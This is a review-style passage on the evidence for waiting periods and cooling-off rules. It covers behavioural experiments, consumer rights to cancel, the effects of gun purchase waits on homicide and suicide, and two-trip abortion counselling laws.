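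Shoppers without a waiting period learned about the discount in the shop. The others had to open a message about it between 4 and 48 hours before shopping. Everyone chose food in the aisle and took it home straight away, so the wait came between learning about the discount and choosing what to buy. Some shoppers could only have the discount on fruit and vegetables. Others could choose to have it on baked goods instead, and made that choice either in the shop or before the wait.

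The discount alone raised spending on fruit and vegetables by about $5.11 a trip, and the wait added another $1.46. The $1.46 estimate pools shoppers who could choose their discount with those who could not. For those with no choice, the wait added $1.14, which could easily be chance (p = 0.34). In the published version, Brownback, Imas and Kuhn (2025) report a 61 percent improvement over the discount alone, which combines the effects of waiting and of letting people choose.

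The experiment also tested for present bias. If the sight of cake tempts people to take the discount on baked goods, more of them should choose the fruit and vegetable discount when they choose hours ahead. But 79 percent chose it both before and after the wait, compared with 76 percent of shoppers who chose in the shop without waiting. The extra spending therefore came from how people used the same discount once they had had time to think about it, not from escaping temptation when they picked it.

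Shoppers who missed the message window lost the discount for that trip, and people who had to wait completed fewer of the four trips they were offered. In the part of the study where nobody could choose a discount, they completed 2.6 on average, compared with 3.0 for those who did not have to wait. Brownback and colleagues found no sign that the dropouts had previously bought unusual amounts of fruit, so their absence probably did not distort the results. Still, a delay that requires an extra step loses some people, even when the step takes a minute on a phone and earns them money.

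### Asking people again

All these experiments brought people back to the decision, whereas a right to cancel requires them to act on their own initiative. In 2016 Paul Harrison and Josh Newton of Deakin University in Australia compared the two approaches in an online survey of 759 people. Harrison describes the survey in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*. Participants made a choice and could then reconsider it.

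The Consumer Action Law Centre's *New research shows cooling off doesn't work* (2016) reports the results. People in one group had a cooling-off right and had to get in touch if they wanted to change their minds, while those in another had to get in touch to confirm their choice. Nobody in either group did. The researchers contacted a third group to ask whether they still wanted to opt in, and 30 percent of them switched to the alternative.

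If the groups were alike to begin with, about 30 percent of the people who kept quiet would also have preferred the alternative. They stayed with a choice they liked less because changing it took some initiative. This is direct evidence for the earlier warning that a low cancellation rate does not mean customers are satisfied. It is not strong evidence of how many real customers would cancel, because survey respondents have less reason to follow up than people facing a bill. The Consumer Action Law Centre, which commissioned the study, was campaigning for the law to require a second agreement from customers.

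Harrison proposes that a sale made in someone's home be cancelled unless the buyer contacts the company 24 to 48 hours after signing to confirm it. He thinks the rule would work best if the seller could not contact the buyer in the meantime, and he expects people who really want a product to confirm. His own experiment gives little support for that expectation, because nobody in it confirmed without a prompt. If real customers behaved the same way, the rule would cancel every sale, including the ones buyers wanted.

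The sales industry objects for a related reason. In The New Daily's *‘Telemarketers are using cooling-off periods against us’* (2016), Anne Whitehouse of the industry body Sales Assured argues that doorstep and telephone selling lowers prices, and that requiring a second agreement would add another barrier. Harrison tells the same newspaper that salespeople are trained to use the cooling-off period to get a signature on the night, because customers are less likely to change their minds once they have signed. The ACCC, Australia's competition and consumer regulator, also recommended an opt-in rule for unsolicited sales after a complaint from the Consumer Action Law Centre (*Misleading and high pressure unsolicited sales practices widespread*).

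A neutral party could ask the buyer to confirm the purchase instead. In the ultimatum experiment, the researchers, who had no stake in the answer, sent the email, and nearly everyone replied. With such a reminder, a confirmation rule would cause fewer buyers to miss out on purchases they wanted because they forgot to confirm, and it would not give the salesman a second chance to pressure them.

### Whether people accept a delay in place of a limit

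In *Paternalism and Deliberation*, Max Grossmann tested whether people see less need for a ban when they can impose a delay. He asked 2,702 people in the United States to set rules for someone else, who would play a game with 25 closed boxes. Each box the player opens is worth $20, but one of the 25 hides a "curveball" that wipes out all the winnings. A player who opens n boxes therefore wins 20n dollars with probability (25 − n)/25. The average payout is highest, at $124.80, when the player opens 12 or 13 boxes.

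Rule-makers in all four groups could cap the number of boxes. In the first group, the player would decide at once. In the second, the player would decide after a day. In the third, the player would decide at once but could revise the decision the next day. Rule-makers in the fourth group could choose whether to make the player wait.

On average, the rule-makers expected players to open 12.2 boxes if they decided at once and 11.1 if they had a day to think. They thought the right number was 9.6, so they expected the wait to bring players closer to a sensible choice. Yet they set nearly the same cap for both groups, averaging 17.4 boxes for players who decided at once and 17.7 for those who waited. The sample was large enough to detect a difference of about one box.

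Rule-makers set caps about as often when they could also impose a wait. The share was 65 percent, compared with 68 percent when they could not impose a wait and the player decided at once, a difference small enough to be chance. Of the rule-makers who could impose a wait, 39 percent did so, and about two-thirds of those also set a cap. Adding this milder tool mainly increased the share who interfered at all, from 68 to 78 percent. Grossmann suggests that rule-makers use the two tools on different people, expecting a wait to nudge moderate players toward caution and wanting a cap to stop the extreme ones.

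The experiment measured what rule-makers want, so it cannot show whether waiting improves decisions. The rule-makers predicted that the wait would move the average player away from the number of boxes that pays best and toward the more cautious number the rule-makers preferred. They also had little at stake, since Grossmann put only four of their rules into effect. The result is still relevant to any proposal to replace a ban with a delay, because people who favour the ban may want both.

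### From the laboratory to real decisions

Random assignment lets researchers conclude that a wait caused a change, and careful timing lets them separate the effect of a delay before choosing from that of a delay before receiving. Both are hard to do when studying a law that applies to everyone. But the people in these experiments were giving up a few euros, some flour or an hour of their time, and researchers tried to make the stakes feel large only in the lottery treatment.

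The emotions were also unusually easy to get over. A responder in the ultimatum game is angry with an anonymous stranger over a single offer, and nothing happens during the wait to renew the anger. Someone angry with a spouse may have another quarrel the next day, and a manager under deadline pressure still has the deadline, which is now closer. The laboratory estimates of s apply to wishes with no continuing source, so they are probably too high for wishes that have one.

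Most of the waits lasted between ten minutes and two days. Imas and colleagues mention an experiment by Dai and Fishbach (2013) in which people who learned of a choice a month ahead chose more patiently. But over a month people can pick up new information or get used to waiting, so it is harder to tell why they chose differently. Imas and colleagues leave open how long a wait needs to be, whether to tell people to use it for thinking, and whether it loses its effect with repetition. Repetition might weaken it, since in the grocery experiment the advantage of adding a choice and a wait to the discount was clearest on the first two of the four trips.

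Waiting does not change every kind of decision. Imas and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Andersen, Gneezy, Kajackaite and Marx, which found that time to reflect made no difference in cheating games or in the dictator game, where one player decides how much money to share with another. Perhaps those players had no strong impulse for the wait to weaken.

The participants also decided alone, whereas boards, committees and companies decide in groups. Oechssler and colleagues cite Bornstein and Yaniv (1998), whose work suggests that groups accept unequal offers more readily than individuals, even without a wait. If discussion already tempers anger, a delay has less anger to reduce. But a group may also share a deadline and a stake in going ahead, and its members can spend the wait persuading one another that they were right the first time. Experiments on individuals cannot show which of these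 effects is stronger.

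## How often consumers use the right to cancel

In 1972 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, issued a rule that lets buyers cancel most door-to-door purchases within three business days. It took effect in 1974. Supporters wanted to protect people from high-pressure selling at home, where buyers can't walk away and may sign just to make the salesman leave. They had little basis for choosing three days. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, thinks lawmakers relied mostly on intuition.

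Another American right to cancel began as a waiting period. In 1968 the House of Representatives voted that when a loan was secured on someone's home, the lender must disclose its terms three days before the deal. House and Senate negotiators replaced this with a right to cancel within three days after the deal, and their report gives no reason for the change. The law also covers many building contractors, because state laws automatically give them a claim on any house they work on.

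The European Union gives consumers fourteen days to withdraw from contracts made online, by phone or away from the seller's premises. For goods, the period starts at delivery, whereas the FTC's three days start at the sale, often before the buyer has seen the product. From 19 June 2026, Directive (EU) 2023/2673 requires traders who sell through a website or app to provide a clearly labelled withdrawal function there, so that customers can withdraw online in a couple of steps.

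### What American sellers report

In 2010 Sovern's research assistants telephoned 1,875 American businesses that they expected to be subject to cancellation rules. Of the 200 that answered questions, 175 were home improvement contractors and 25 were gyms. The assistants could not survey pure door-to-door sellers because so few were left. Among the 155 businesses that gave customers written notice of the right to cancel, 35 percent said buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29 percent put the rate below 1 percent. Only 3 percent reported a rate of 10 percent or more.

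Older studies found much the same. About 44 dealers responded to a 1969 Yale study of a one-day right to cancel in Connecticut, and seven of them said a customer had used it. The FTC sponsored two surveys in 1981. One covered more than 1,400 consumers, many of whom had recently bought something at home, at a sales party or at work, and none had cancelled under the rule. In the other, by Walker Research, executives of direct-selling companies estimated that customers cancelled 0.3 percent of all contracts within three days. Companies with any cancellations reported an average rate of 6 percent. Both figures can be right if a few large companies with very low rates account for most of the contracts.

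Sovern also compared sellers who told customers about the right with sellers who only gave written notice. Of the 51 who never mentioned it, 53 percent said buyers never cancelled, compared with 27 percent of the 106 who mentioned it. Sovern concludes that the law should require sellers to tell buyers about the right aloud. Many people sign contracts without reading them, and hearing about the right from the seller may make cancelling seem more acceptable.

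Such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but telling customers about the right may not explain all of it. Sellers chose whether to mention the right, and one contractor did so when a customer was "hemming and hawing". If others did the same, customers' doubts led to both the mention of the right and the cancellation. The sellers who didn't mention the right may also have had fewer customers, and so fewer chances to see a cancellation. If 1 percent of buyers cancel, a seller with fifty contracts has about a 60 percent chance of never having seen a cancellation, while one with five hundred has less than a 1 percent chance.

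The right to cancel seems to cost sellers little. Before the FTC adopted its rule, a lawyer for the direct-selling company Amway told senators that a similar bill would bring "a total destruction of our industry". In 2010, 65 percent of the sellers who answered the question said the right had cost them nothing, and 18 percent said it had cost them very little. In the earlier Walker survey, about half of the executives reported costs, mainly for printing, staff and lost commissions. Sovern suggests that some of them were remembering the expense of adapting to a new rule.

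### A higher rate in Victoria

The 2009 study by Consumer Affairs Victoria covered consumers as well as sellers. It combined 1,500 telephone interviews with 32 in-depth interviews, some with people who had cancelled a contract and others with people who had had problems but not cancelled. About 8 percent of Victorians had used a legal right to cancel in the previous two years. Only 43 percent had bought or cancelled anything the law covered, so nearly one in five of those who could have used the right did so. The rate per contract must be lower, because many people sign several contracts in two years. Such surveys also rely on people's memory, which can be wrong. Another 11 percent of Victorians said they had cancelled something, but the researchers could not tell whether they had used a cooling-off right, a warranty or a shop's own refund policy.

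Even so, the rate is far above what most of Sovern's sellers reported, probably because the purchases were different. Gas and electricity contracts made up 59 percent of the Victorian cancellations, and four-fifths of the cancellations followed a telephone or doorstep sale. Nobody in the Victorian survey had cancelled a building contract. Builders of new homes told the researchers that customers usually spend 12 to 15 weeks on quotes, soil tests and drawings before they sign, and that 20 to 25 percent pull out during that time. Most of Sovern's contractors presumably did smaller jobs, but they also often have to visit and prepare an estimate before anyone signs. Sovern's survey, made up mostly of contractors, therefore probably understates how often people cancel after a quick sale.

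The Victorian figures also suggest that a three-day cooling-off period is short. Telephone and doorstep buyers had ten days to cancel, and slightly more than half of those who cancelled took longer than three. Some would have cancelled sooner under a three-day deadline, but others would have missed it.

A third of those who had bought something covered by the law did not know at the time that they could cancel. Others thought the cooling-off period was a trial period and complained that ten days was too short to test a product. Sellers sometimes made cancelling harder. One telemarketing company insisted that customers could not cancel until their documents arrived in the post, although some wanted to cancel the next day.

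### Why so few people cancel

Low use of the right has at least four possible explanations. Buyers who want to cancel may not know that they can, or may never get round to it. The right may deter sellers from using high-pressure tactics, so that fewer buyers have anything to regret. Most buyers may have been content all along. Or buyers may regret the purchase only after the deadline. All four would lead to few cancellations, so other evidence is needed to tell them apart.

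| Explanation | Buyers who want to cancel at the deadline | Effect of a neutral reminder before the deadline | Effect of a new right on sales pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right is illusory | Many | Many more cancel | None |
| The right deters bad selling | Few | Small | Pressure falls |
| Buyers are content | Few | Small | None, because there was little to begin with |
| Regret comes too late | Few, but more after delivery | Small | None |

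Some evidence suggests that the right has little practical effect for many buyers unless someone draws their attention to it. When a company in Victoria that sold investment courses at seminars promoted a refund period to its customers, about 70 percent applied for a refund, and the company stopped promoting it. Consumer Affairs Victoria also cites an Australian survey about timeshares, in which twice as many people were likely to cancel if the notice of the right was prominent in the paperwork. These results fit the Deakin experiment, in which nobody reconsidered until the researchers asked. The investment company is an extreme case, though, and the 70 percent estimate came from an employee's memory.

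Ignorance of the right explains less in the 1981 consumer survey, where 80 percent of buyers said they had been told of it before they agreed to the purchase. Timing seems to matter more, since about 82 percent received the product only after the three days were over, and just seven people were dissatisfied before it arrived. A right that expires before delivery can help buyers who regret giving in to a salesman, but not those who later find the product is no good. Of the 28 buyers whom the researchers asked about their dissatisfaction, 87 percent had done nothing about it, most often because they "weren't that dissatisfied". About a quarter thought complaining would do no good, and as many did not want to offend the salesperson.

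The economist Fred McChesney argued in 1984 that the FTC's rule addressed a problem that hardly existed. The Walker survey gives his view some support. Among executives who knew how their company had operated before the rule, 81 percent said customers could already cancel, and usually had more than three days to do so. But executives of established companies are unreliable sources on dishonest sellers in their trade. The companies that refused to talk to Sovern may also have been the ones whose customers most needed to cancel.

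It is hard to tell whether the right to cancel deters high-pressure selling. Several state officials told the FTC that complaints about doorstep sellers had fallen sharply once their states adopted the right. But in Michigan, which already had one, a consumer agency reported that of 68 people with complaints about doorstep sales, only seven had tried to cancel within three business days. Sovern finds it implausible that the right deters dishonest sellers, because they are unlikely to worry about cancellations if these are rare.

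A seller who behaves well because customers can cancel would also report few cancellations and low costs, so such reports don't show that the right has no effect. Its strength as a deterrent depends on how many customers would cancel if the seller started to pressure them. The 70 percent refund rate suggests that this number can be very large when customers know they can get out. But the deterrent is much weaker where a third of buyers don't know and sellers can influence how many find out.

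Better data could help distinguish between the explanations. A neutral party could contact a random half of a seller's customers a day before the deadline and ask whether they want to keep the contract. If many more of them cancelled than in the other half, ignorance or inertia would have to be a large part of the explanation. Asking the same people again a month after delivery would show how often regret comes too late to cancel. To test deterrence, researchers would need to track complaints and sales tactics in places that adopt a right to cancel and in similar places that don't.

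Sovern proposes a comparison of this kind for telephone sales, which only some states' cancellation laws cover. The 1981 consumer survey had already included one. In states with a right to cancel telephone purchases, 77 percent of buyers were very satisfied, compared with 70 percent elsewhere. But the samples were small, and people in states without the right were slightly more likely to believe they had it. The survey therefore can't show that the right made buyers happier, and it gives another reason to doubt that buyers know the law.

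### When the right helps the seller

A right to cancel may even lead more people into bad purchases. In *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection*, Hoeppner predicts that too many people will sign at the door and too few will cancel afterwards, because salesmen will work to make the commitment last. For instance, a salesman may make a large request and then replace it with a smaller one, so that the customer feels she owes him a concession. The effort of cancelling, however slight, gives her another reason to keep the purchase.

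Sovern cites studies in which people at a racetrack became more confident in a horse after betting on it. In another study, people who held only a coupon for a restaurant began to prefer that restaurant. Buyers might therefore become attached to a vacuum cleaner that is still in the warehouse, and delaying delivery until the cancellation deadline would only partly prevent this.

Some sellers use the right to cancel as a selling point. An introduction agent, who matches single people for a fee, told the Victorian researchers that the cancellation period "definitely helps them commit". Agents also call customers who try to cancel, and one estimated that only a third of these customers still cancel. But when salespeople at a telecommunications company used the right as a selling point, 20 percent of customers cancelled. The rate fell to 5 percent after the company told the salespeople to stop.

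That result supports half of Hoeppner's prediction. The lure presumably persuaded doubtful people to sign, but many of them canceled. The company would have needed about 19 percent more people to sign to end up with as many customers as before, and it decided the practice wasn't worth it. The lure is more profitable for sellers who can keep customers from changing their minds. In Sovern's survey, 31 percent of sellers thought the right made people more willing to buy, while 58 percent did not.

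Hoeppner's proposed confirmation rule resembles the German rule that a contract signed by a minor generally becomes valid only if a parent or guardian approves it. In a doorstep sale, the buyer would have to give that approval later.

### Online returns and the case for a right at all

Consumers cancel much more often when they buy without seeing the goods. Eidenmüller's *Why Withdrawal Rights?* puts the rate at 2 to 5 percent for doorstep sales and 15 to 35 percent for distance sales, which include online and catalogue orders. One of his sources, a British survey from 2003, gives about 6 percent for doorstep sales, still well below the range for distance sales. In Germany, the rate for distance sales rose from 24 percent in 1998 to 35 percent in 2004.

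These figures don't show that two weeks of reflection cures impulsive buying, because customers often return goods for other reasons. People who order shoes online can't tell whether they fit until they arrive, so a return usually means that the customer has learned something about the shoes. In a 2010 survey of 385 German retailers, customers returned 28.5 percent of shoes and clothing but only 12.8 percent of gifts. Ten percent of customers account for 40 percent of all withdrawals, which suggests that some people routinely order several things and keep one. A few customers use the right to borrow goods, and retailers described wedding dresses that came back after a single occasion.

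Eidenmüller thinks the two kinds of sale need different rules. A right to withdraw weakens the principle that people must keep their contracts, and sellers pass its cost on to all customers, including those who never use it. He therefore thinks the law should grant the right only where its benefits clearly exceed its costs. For distance sales, he would have sellers offer each buyer a choice between a contract with a right to withdraw and a slightly cheaper one without it. The price difference would work like an insurance premium, and people who never return anything could stop paying for those who do.

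Eidenmüller explains why enough buyers would pay for the right to cancel by citing evidence that people overestimate small risks. But by his own figures, the risk that an online purchase disappoints is not small, and the same evidence also shows that people underestimate large risks. His additional argument that people shop online often enough to learn from a mistake is stronger.

He would keep the right compulsory for doorstep sales, because the pressure that makes someone buy could also make her waive the right. This can happen with used cars in Victoria, where the law lets buyers waive their three-day cooling-off period. Some dealers there obtained waivers for 30 to 40 percent of sales. In most cases the buyer first heard of the waiver when she came to collect the car, and signed because she wanted to drive it home.

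A compulsory right to cancel is harder to justify for timeshares, loans and life insurance. A buyer who doesn't understand a complicated loan today will probably not understand it in two weeks either. Eidenmüller still supports the right for these contracts, because a mistake can be ruinous, salespeople often apply pressure, and a delay gives the buyer time to ask for advice.

He rejects a confirmation rule, though he agrees that it would help buyers who can't admit a mistake to themselves. He argues that most buyers would confirm, so the rule would add paperwork to many sound contracts. He adds that it would encourage people to order things for temporary use and then let the contract lapse. The second objection doesn't apply if the seller delivers only after confirmation, because buyers then couldn't use the goods, such as a wedding dress, before letting the contract lapse. The paperwork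 would remain, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how many buyers would want to withdraw if asked.

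## Waiting periods for buying guns and their effect on deaths

As of January 2024, six American states and the District of Columbia required all gun buyers to wait, and four more states required a wait for certain guns, such as handguns. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* puts the waits at 3 to 14 days. Maine and New Mexico also passed waiting periods that year. Most evidence on how waiting periods affect deaths comes from comparing states.

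### How a before-and-after comparison works

*Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* points out that states with strict gun laws also tend to have fewer guns, so comparing states at a single moment is misleading. In 2020 New Jersey and Massachusetts had 1.8 firearm suicides per 100,000 people and Wyoming had 20.9, but that gap can't be credited to the laws. The review therefore follows RAND, a research institute that assesses studies of gun policy, and counts only studies with data on deaths from both before and after a law changes.

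Violence rises and falls across the whole country, so comparing one state before and after it adopts a waiting period isn't enough to show the law's effect. Researchers therefore compare the change in that state with the change in states that kept their laws the same, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose gun homicides fall from 6.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 in a state that adopts a wait, a drop of 25 percent, and from 5.0 to 4.5 in other states, a drop of 10 percent. Without the wait, the first state's rate would presumably have fallen by 10 percent too, to 5.4. The actual rate is 17 percent lower than that, and researchers using this method attribute the difference to the wait.

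With many states and years, researchers fit an equation such as

log(death rate) = state effect + year effect + β × wait + γ × background check + other factors

The state effect accounts for permanent differences between states, and the year effect accounts for changes that affect all states at the same time. The coefficient of interest, β, measures how much the death rate shifts when a state has a waiting period.

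This method works only if deaths in the adopting state would have followed the same trend as deaths in the comparison states had there been no waiting period. If homicides there were already falling faster, or if the state hired more police in the year it adopted the wait, the method attributes to the wait a decline that would have happened without it. The law must also have no effect on the comparison states, but it may affect them if buyers can get guns across a border.

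### The estimate of 17 percent

*Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) applied the method to every change in state handgun waiting periods from 1970 to 2014. It defined a waiting period as any mandatory delay or any permit system covering both dealers and private sellers. By that definition, 44 states (counting the District of Columbia) had a waiting period at some point.

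They found that waits reduced gun homicides by about 17 percent, or 36 deaths a year in an average state. Their standard errors imply a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 28 percent, so the data are consistent with both a small effect and a very large one. Gun suicides fell by 7 to 11 percent, depending on which other factors they controlled for. With the most controls, the estimate is 7 percent, with a confidence interval from 4 to 10 percent.

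The effect of a waiting period is hard to measure when states choose when to adopt one. A legislature may act after an unusually bad year, and deaths may then fall back for reasons unrelated to the law. The Brady Act, a federal law that took effect in February 1994, forced 19 states to add a wait. It required background checks on people buying handguns from licensed dealers, and a five-day wait so that local police could carry out the checks. States that already had a wait, or could check records instantly, did not have to add one. The wait was temporary, and a national instant-check system replaced it in November 1998.

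Luca and colleagues repeated their analysis for 1990 to 1998, using only this episode. Gun homicides again fell by 17 percent (interval 5 to 27) and gun suicides by 6 percent (2 to 10). Ludwig and Cook's earlier evaluation, *Homicide and Suicide Rates Associated With Implementation of the Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act*, found no reliable effect on homicide. Luca and colleagues attribute this to its list of affected states, which classifies 16 states differently from theirs. Tennessee, for example, already required a fifteen-day wait, so the Act could not have introduced one there.

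Neither result passes all the further tests in the paper's supplement. The main estimates weight states by population. If every state counts equally, the fall in gun homicides shrinks to 7 percent, which could easily be chance, and to 2 percent in the Brady years. Luca and colleagues infer that waits work better in large states. They may be right, but it also means that the headline figure depends heavily on a few states, with Pennsylvania and Florida contributing most to the estimated fall. Leaving out any single state still gives an estimated fall.

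The estimated 7 percent fall in gun suicides holds up when states count equally, but it shrinks to 1 percent after accounting for each state's own long-run trend, with an interval from a 4 percent fall to a 2 percent rise. The 7 percent may therefore largely reflect states where gun suicides were already trending more favorably than elsewhere. The estimated fall in gun homicides persists after the same adjustment, at 12 percent.

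The timing of the drop in gun homicides is only moderate evidence that waiting periods caused it. Luca and colleagues note that the effect on homicide does not appear until a state adopts its waiting period, and the reduction they estimate is much larger and clearer a year after adoption, at about 16 percent. But gun homicides were already about 7 percent below their earlier level in the year before adoption, which could be chance or the start of a decline the waiting period didn't cause.

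### Why other studies disagree

*Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun* (Edwards, Nesson and colleagues, 2018) finds nearly the opposite pattern, with 2 to 5 percent fewer firearm suicides when purchases are delayed and no statistically significant change in homicide. The study uses changes within states in whether purchases are delayed and for how long, including delays caused by licensing.

A 2024 analysis, *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, estimates the effects of six kinds of gun law from the fifth year after they begin. Its estimates for waiting periods are close to zero for both gun homicides and gun suicides, with wide margins of uncertainty. It puts the probability that waiting periods reduce gun homicides at 53 percent, and gun suicides at 71 percent. It estimates a 5 percent fall in all gun deaths together, which is larger than its estimate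 for either homicides or suicides and indicates how noisy these figures are.

Koenig and Schindler (2018), in *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership and Homicides*, study a change in demand for guns while the laws stayed the same. Americans began buying far more guns in late 2012, around the time of the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, and the surge lasted six months. Handgun sales rose less in states that prevented immediate purchases, and homicide rates there were 3 percent lower over the same period than in states that allowed them. This design avoids bias from when states choose to adopt laws, but it assumes that people in both groups of states were equally eager to buy. States with delays may have had fewer people who wanted a gun.

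| Study | Change in gun homicides (95% range) | Change in gun suicides (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues, main estimate | −17% (−28 to −5) | −7% (−10 to −4) |
| Same, Brady Act years | −17% (−27 to −5) | −6% (−10 to −2) |
| Same, with state trends | −12% (−20 to −3) | −1% (−4 to +2) |
| Same, states counted equally | −7% (−18 to +6) | −6% (−9 to −3) |
| Edwards and colleagues | No significant change in homicides | −2% to −5% (range of estimates) |
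| *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* | −1% (−13 to +14) | −2% (−9 to +6) |
| Koenig and Schindler | −3% (all homicides, during the surge) | Not estimated |

The estimates disagree less than they seem to. The 2024 range excludes a 17 percent fall in gun homicides, but both it and the main interval from Luca and colleagues include falls of 5 to 13 percent. Koenig and Schindler's 3 percent estimate measures only the effect of delays on an unusual surge in purchases, so it should be lower than the full effect of a waiting period.

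The remaining differences between studies probably come mostly from choices in the analysis. Researchers have to decide whether a permit system counts as a wait, whether to give Wyoming as much weight as Florida, and which other laws to include. In Luca and colleagues' alternative estimates, such choices can move the homicide figure from 17 percent to 7 with the same data. Several studies agree on suicide, but they are not independent confirmations because they draw on many of the same law changes and deaths.

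Reviewers have more confidence in the suicide finding than in the homicide finding. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls*, a 2026 paper on statistical methods, cites a literature review that found "moderate evidence" that waits reduce firearm suicides. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries* calls the evidence on firearm homicides limited. Waits seem likely to reduce gun suicides by a few percent. They may well reduce gun homicides too, but probably by less than 17 percent.

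### Cooling off, giving up, or failing a check

Luca and colleagues offer cooling off as the main explanation. Even brief anger can cause violence, and they cite Card and Dahl's finding that domestic violence rises 10 percent after the local professional football team loses a game it was expected to win.

But cooling off alone can hardly explain a 17 percent fall in gun homicides. A wait of a few days directly prevents only killings that would have happened within days of a purchase, so at least one gun homicide in six would have to involve a gun just bought from a dealer. None of these studies measured that share, but one in six seems implausibly high. Cooling off could much more easily explain a 2 to 5 percent fall in gun suicides. If, for illustration, a tenth of gun suicides involved a newly bought gun, a wait that prevented half of those would reduce the total by 5 percent.

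Buyers may also give up. The sales figures in Koenig and Schindler support this, because a wait of about a week can't postpone many purchases beyond a six-month surge, so some people must never have bought the gun. Koenig and Schindler find the pattern hard to reconcile with fully rational buyers and suggest that people bought on impulse. A second trip to the shop could also have put some of them off, just as an extra step on a phone made some grocery shoppers lose their discount. Either way, those who gave up had no new gun the following year, so this mechanism could prevent deaths long after the wait ended. The effect should then grow as the gap in ownership widens, but Luca and colleagues estimate that the fall in homicides was nearly complete a year after adoption.

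Background checks are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because the Brady Act was meant to stop people who could not legally own a gun from buying one. Every state that gained a wait from the Act also gained checks. Luca and colleagues can separate the two effects only because eight other states gained checks without a new wait, and four more replaced the wait with instant checks partway through. They estimate that the wait, rather than the checks, reduced gun homicides. Without adjusting for checks or other factors, the fall in gun homicides during the Brady years is 10 percent and could be due to chance. The estimated effect of the checks is so imprecise that over the full period it could be anywhere from a 17 percent fall in gun homicides to a 26 percent rise.

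Newer laws should make it easier to isolate the effect of the delay itself. Murphy, Rowen and Wynosky (2026), in their *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* against Maine's law, report that the national background check system now settles over 90 percent of checks within seconds or minutes. At least 14 states have dropped their waits since that system began. Maine's 72-hour wait involves no investigation, so any fall in deaths there could not come from officials having more time to check buyers.

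### Other methods, and guns already at home

A waiting period saves fewer lives if people turn to other weapons, but there is little sign of this for homicide. Luca and colleagues estimate that non-gun homicides fell by 3 percent, which could be due to chance. This estimate also helps test whether a general decline in violence explains the results, since such a decline would have reduced both gun and non-gun homicides. The test is imperfect because non-gun homicides were 8 to 10 percent lower in the first two years after adoption, before most of the difference faded.

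The effect on suicide is less clear. Edwards and colleagues find no significant rise in suicides by other means. Luca and colleagues, in the version of their analysis that includes state trends, find that non-gun suicides rise by about 5 percent and total suicides do not fall. Waiting periods would still save lives if some people switched to less lethal methods. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death* gives the fatality rate of suicide attempts as about 90 percent with a gun and 53 percent by hanging. If a hundred people switched from guns to hanging, about 37 more would survive, assuming they were no more determined than others who attempt hanging.

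In a 2025 study summarised in ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*, Arnold and Priestley estimate that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by about 5 percent and all suicides by 2 percent. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period, which suggests that some people near the border avoid the delay by buying a gun in the other state.

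A waiting period does not affect access to a gun already in the house. In *The Association Between the Purchase of a Handgun and Homicide or Suicide*, Cummings and Koepsell compared 353 suicide victims and 117 homicide victims with similar people who had not died that way. Buying a handgun from a licensed dealer was associated with about twice the risk of either kind of death. The difference lasted more than five years, which means much of the danger came long after a wait of a few days would have ended. Buyers may have been at greater risk to begin with, so the gun need not be the whole cause.

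Some suicidal wishes also outlast the waiting period. Wintemute, Wright and colleagues (1999) followed 238,292 people who bought handguns in California in 1991, when the state already made handgun buyers wait, and found that suicide was their leading cause of death in the first year after purchase.

### Buyers in danger, and the courts

A waiting period can endanger someone who is under threat. Murphy and colleagues, who represent gun dealers and others in Maine, describe a young woman with a stalker. The police advised her to buy a gun because they were an hour's drive away. Delaying a sound wish is usually just inconvenient, but in her case it could be fatal. Murphy and colleagues also argue that a state may not treat the mere wish to exercise a constitutional right as a reason for suspicion.

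The state comparisons include deaths of people whom a waiting period left without a gun to defend themselves. If there were many such deaths, homicides would rise when states adopted waiting periods, and none of these studies finds a significant rise. But there could be too few to detect in the totals, and the studies do not count the assaults and threats that people survive.

American courts disagree about whether waiting periods are constitutional. In 2025 the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit held that New Mexico's seven-day wait was unconstitutional. In April 2026 the First Circuit found Maine's 72-hour wait likely constitutional. The Duke Center for Firearms Law's *First Circuit Upholds 72-Hour Waiting Period Law* (2026) explains the court's reasoning that the Second Amendment protects keeping and carrying guns, whereas Maine's law governs what happens before a buyer has one.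 On 19 October the Supreme Court declined to hear the Maine case, without giving reasons. The wait stays in force while the lawsuit continues in a lower court, according to Newsradio WGAN's *U.S. Supreme Court Declines to Hear Appeal of Maine 72-Hour Waiting Period* (2026). New Mexico had kept enforcing its wait against everyone except the people who had sued. In November it agreed to stop, according to a press release from the gun-rights group that brought a second case, reproduced in JPFO's *NEW MEXICO AGREES TO HALT ENFORCEMENT OF FIREARMS PURCHASE WAITING PERIOD* (2026).

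## Waiting periods for medical procedures and divorce

A waiting period for guns succeeds if fewer people die, whatever kept the buyers away. A fall in abortions or divorces is harder to interpret. If fewer women have abortions after a state introduces a wait, that is evidence that cooling off works only to the extent that women reconsidered and decided to have the child. Some may have wanted an abortion as much as before but couldn't take a second day off work, so the wait amounted to a ban for them. Others may have had the abortion later or in another state, so that the number fell in one place without anyone changing their mind.

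### One trip or two

American abortion laws help to tell these explanations apart, because states with similar waiting periods differ in how many clinic trips they require. In 2018, 26 states made women wait between counselling and an abortion, usually for 24 hours. In 15 of them, a woman could get the counselling by phone, by post or online, so she needed only one trip to the clinic. The other 11 required counselling in person, so she had to make two trips. Both kinds of law give her time to think, but a second trip also adds travel and childcare costs and lost wages.

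Myers (2021), in *Cooling off or Burdened?*, compared the two kinds of law using changes within states from 1992 to 2018. One-trip laws delayed some abortions slightly but caused no substantial lasting fall in their number. Two-trip laws cut the abortion rate among residents by 8.9 percent and raised the share of abortions in the second trimester, after the twelfth week, by 19.1 percent. Before the laws took effect, trends in the affected states were similar to those elsewhere, which makes it more likely that the laws caused the changes.

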